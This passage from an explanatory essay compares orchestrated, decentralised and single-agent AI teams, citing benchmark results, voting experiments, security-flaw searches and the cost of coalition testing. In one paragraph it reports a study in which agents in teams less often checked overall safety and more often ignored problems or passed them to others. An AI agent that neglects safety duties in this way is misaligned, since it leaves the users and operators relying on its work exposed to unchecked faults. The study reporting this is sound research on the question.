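| Task | Single agent | With orchestrator | Decentralised |
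|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning game | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Neither arrangement is consistently better, and the gaps between them are at most five points. Coordination also added similar amounts of work, equal to 285% of a single agent's work with an orchestrator and 263% without. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' records that errors multiplied by 4.4 as they passed through teams with an orchestrator and by 7.8 in decentralised teams. But this factor didn't predict success once they accounted for other features of the teams, so it is weak evidence for orchestrators.

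Central control has a clearer advantage when the decisive facts are scattered. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted for one. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A better voting rule would not have helped the groups much, because most of the agents already believed the wrong answer when they voted.

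Agents can do well without a leader when they are searching for something and can recognise a success. In a test by Anthropic, 45 agents shared a forum and could look for security flaws wherever they liked. On Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while independent agents with assigned locations found 21 with 6.5 million. Much of this gain came from searching outside the assigned locations. Within those locations, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. They had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than either alone.

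In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents no roles and let them share notes in a common directory. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar problems, such a team solved as many tasks as a group of independent agents four times its size. With 33 agents, the success rates were 8.0% for the team and 4.6% for independent attempts. Four agents also compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, while the best earlier version by people was 2,461 bytes. Park and colleagues found that independent agents can do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

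A leaderless team may also neglect duties not assigned to any agent. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams that built software or wrote consulting proposals. Compared with single agents, agents in teams less often checked whether the whole system was safe, and more often ignored problems or treated them as somebody else's responsibility. Letting agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for safety did help, as did having a coordinator publish a list of safety requirements.

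These experiments support putting someone in charge when facts are scattered or a duty has no natural owner, but they aren't evidence against auctions. An auction is usually a form of central control too, because an auctioneer collects the bids and announces the result. A planner that ran an auction could record every bid, which would give the shop a better explanation of why a coder got the job than "the manager chose it".

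### Theorems and hard calculations

Computational difficulty can't explain why these methods aren't used for small teams of agents. Five agents can form 31 coalitions, divide into teams in 52 ways and arrive in 120 orders, and a computer can enumerate all of these almost instantly. A VCG auction with five bidders requires at most six optimisations. NP-hardness becomes a problem only with far more agents or items.

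The impossibility theorems apply even in very small groups. Arrow's theorem holds with as few as two voters and three options, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's with one buyer and one seller. But the theorems concern participants who have conflicting interests or private information they may want to hide, and a single owner's agents mostly have neither.

Measuring what each coalition is worth remains the harder part. At the earlier price of $150 per coalition, testing all 31 would cost the shop $4,650, and it would have to repeat many of the tests whenever it replaced a model. Setting up a manager that guesses instead costs almost nothing.

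### Doing without a team

Developers can also avoid the question by using one agent. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent that had the same tools, on ten benchmarks. Only one scored higher than the single agent, and its lead was within the margin of error. The other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower and offered a worse balance of accuracy and cost. These systems ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

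The tests by Vals AI used more recent models and 50 web applications. Each set-up ran once.

| Model and effort | Single agent: score | Team: score | Single agent: cost | Team: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

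Only the first difference in score, 7.3 points for Sol at medium effort, was statistically significant. A developer could also have run Sol alone at maximum effort, which scored higher than the medium-effort team but cost $1.75 more per application and took about three times as long.

The two models also ran their teams differently. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually first wrote down how the parts would fit together, then ran builders and testers in successive waves, and its teams took longer than its single agents. In both cases, every subagent worked under the same lead, and how the lead divided the work affected the time and cost. An auction could only have assigned the parts to subagents after the lead had divided the work.
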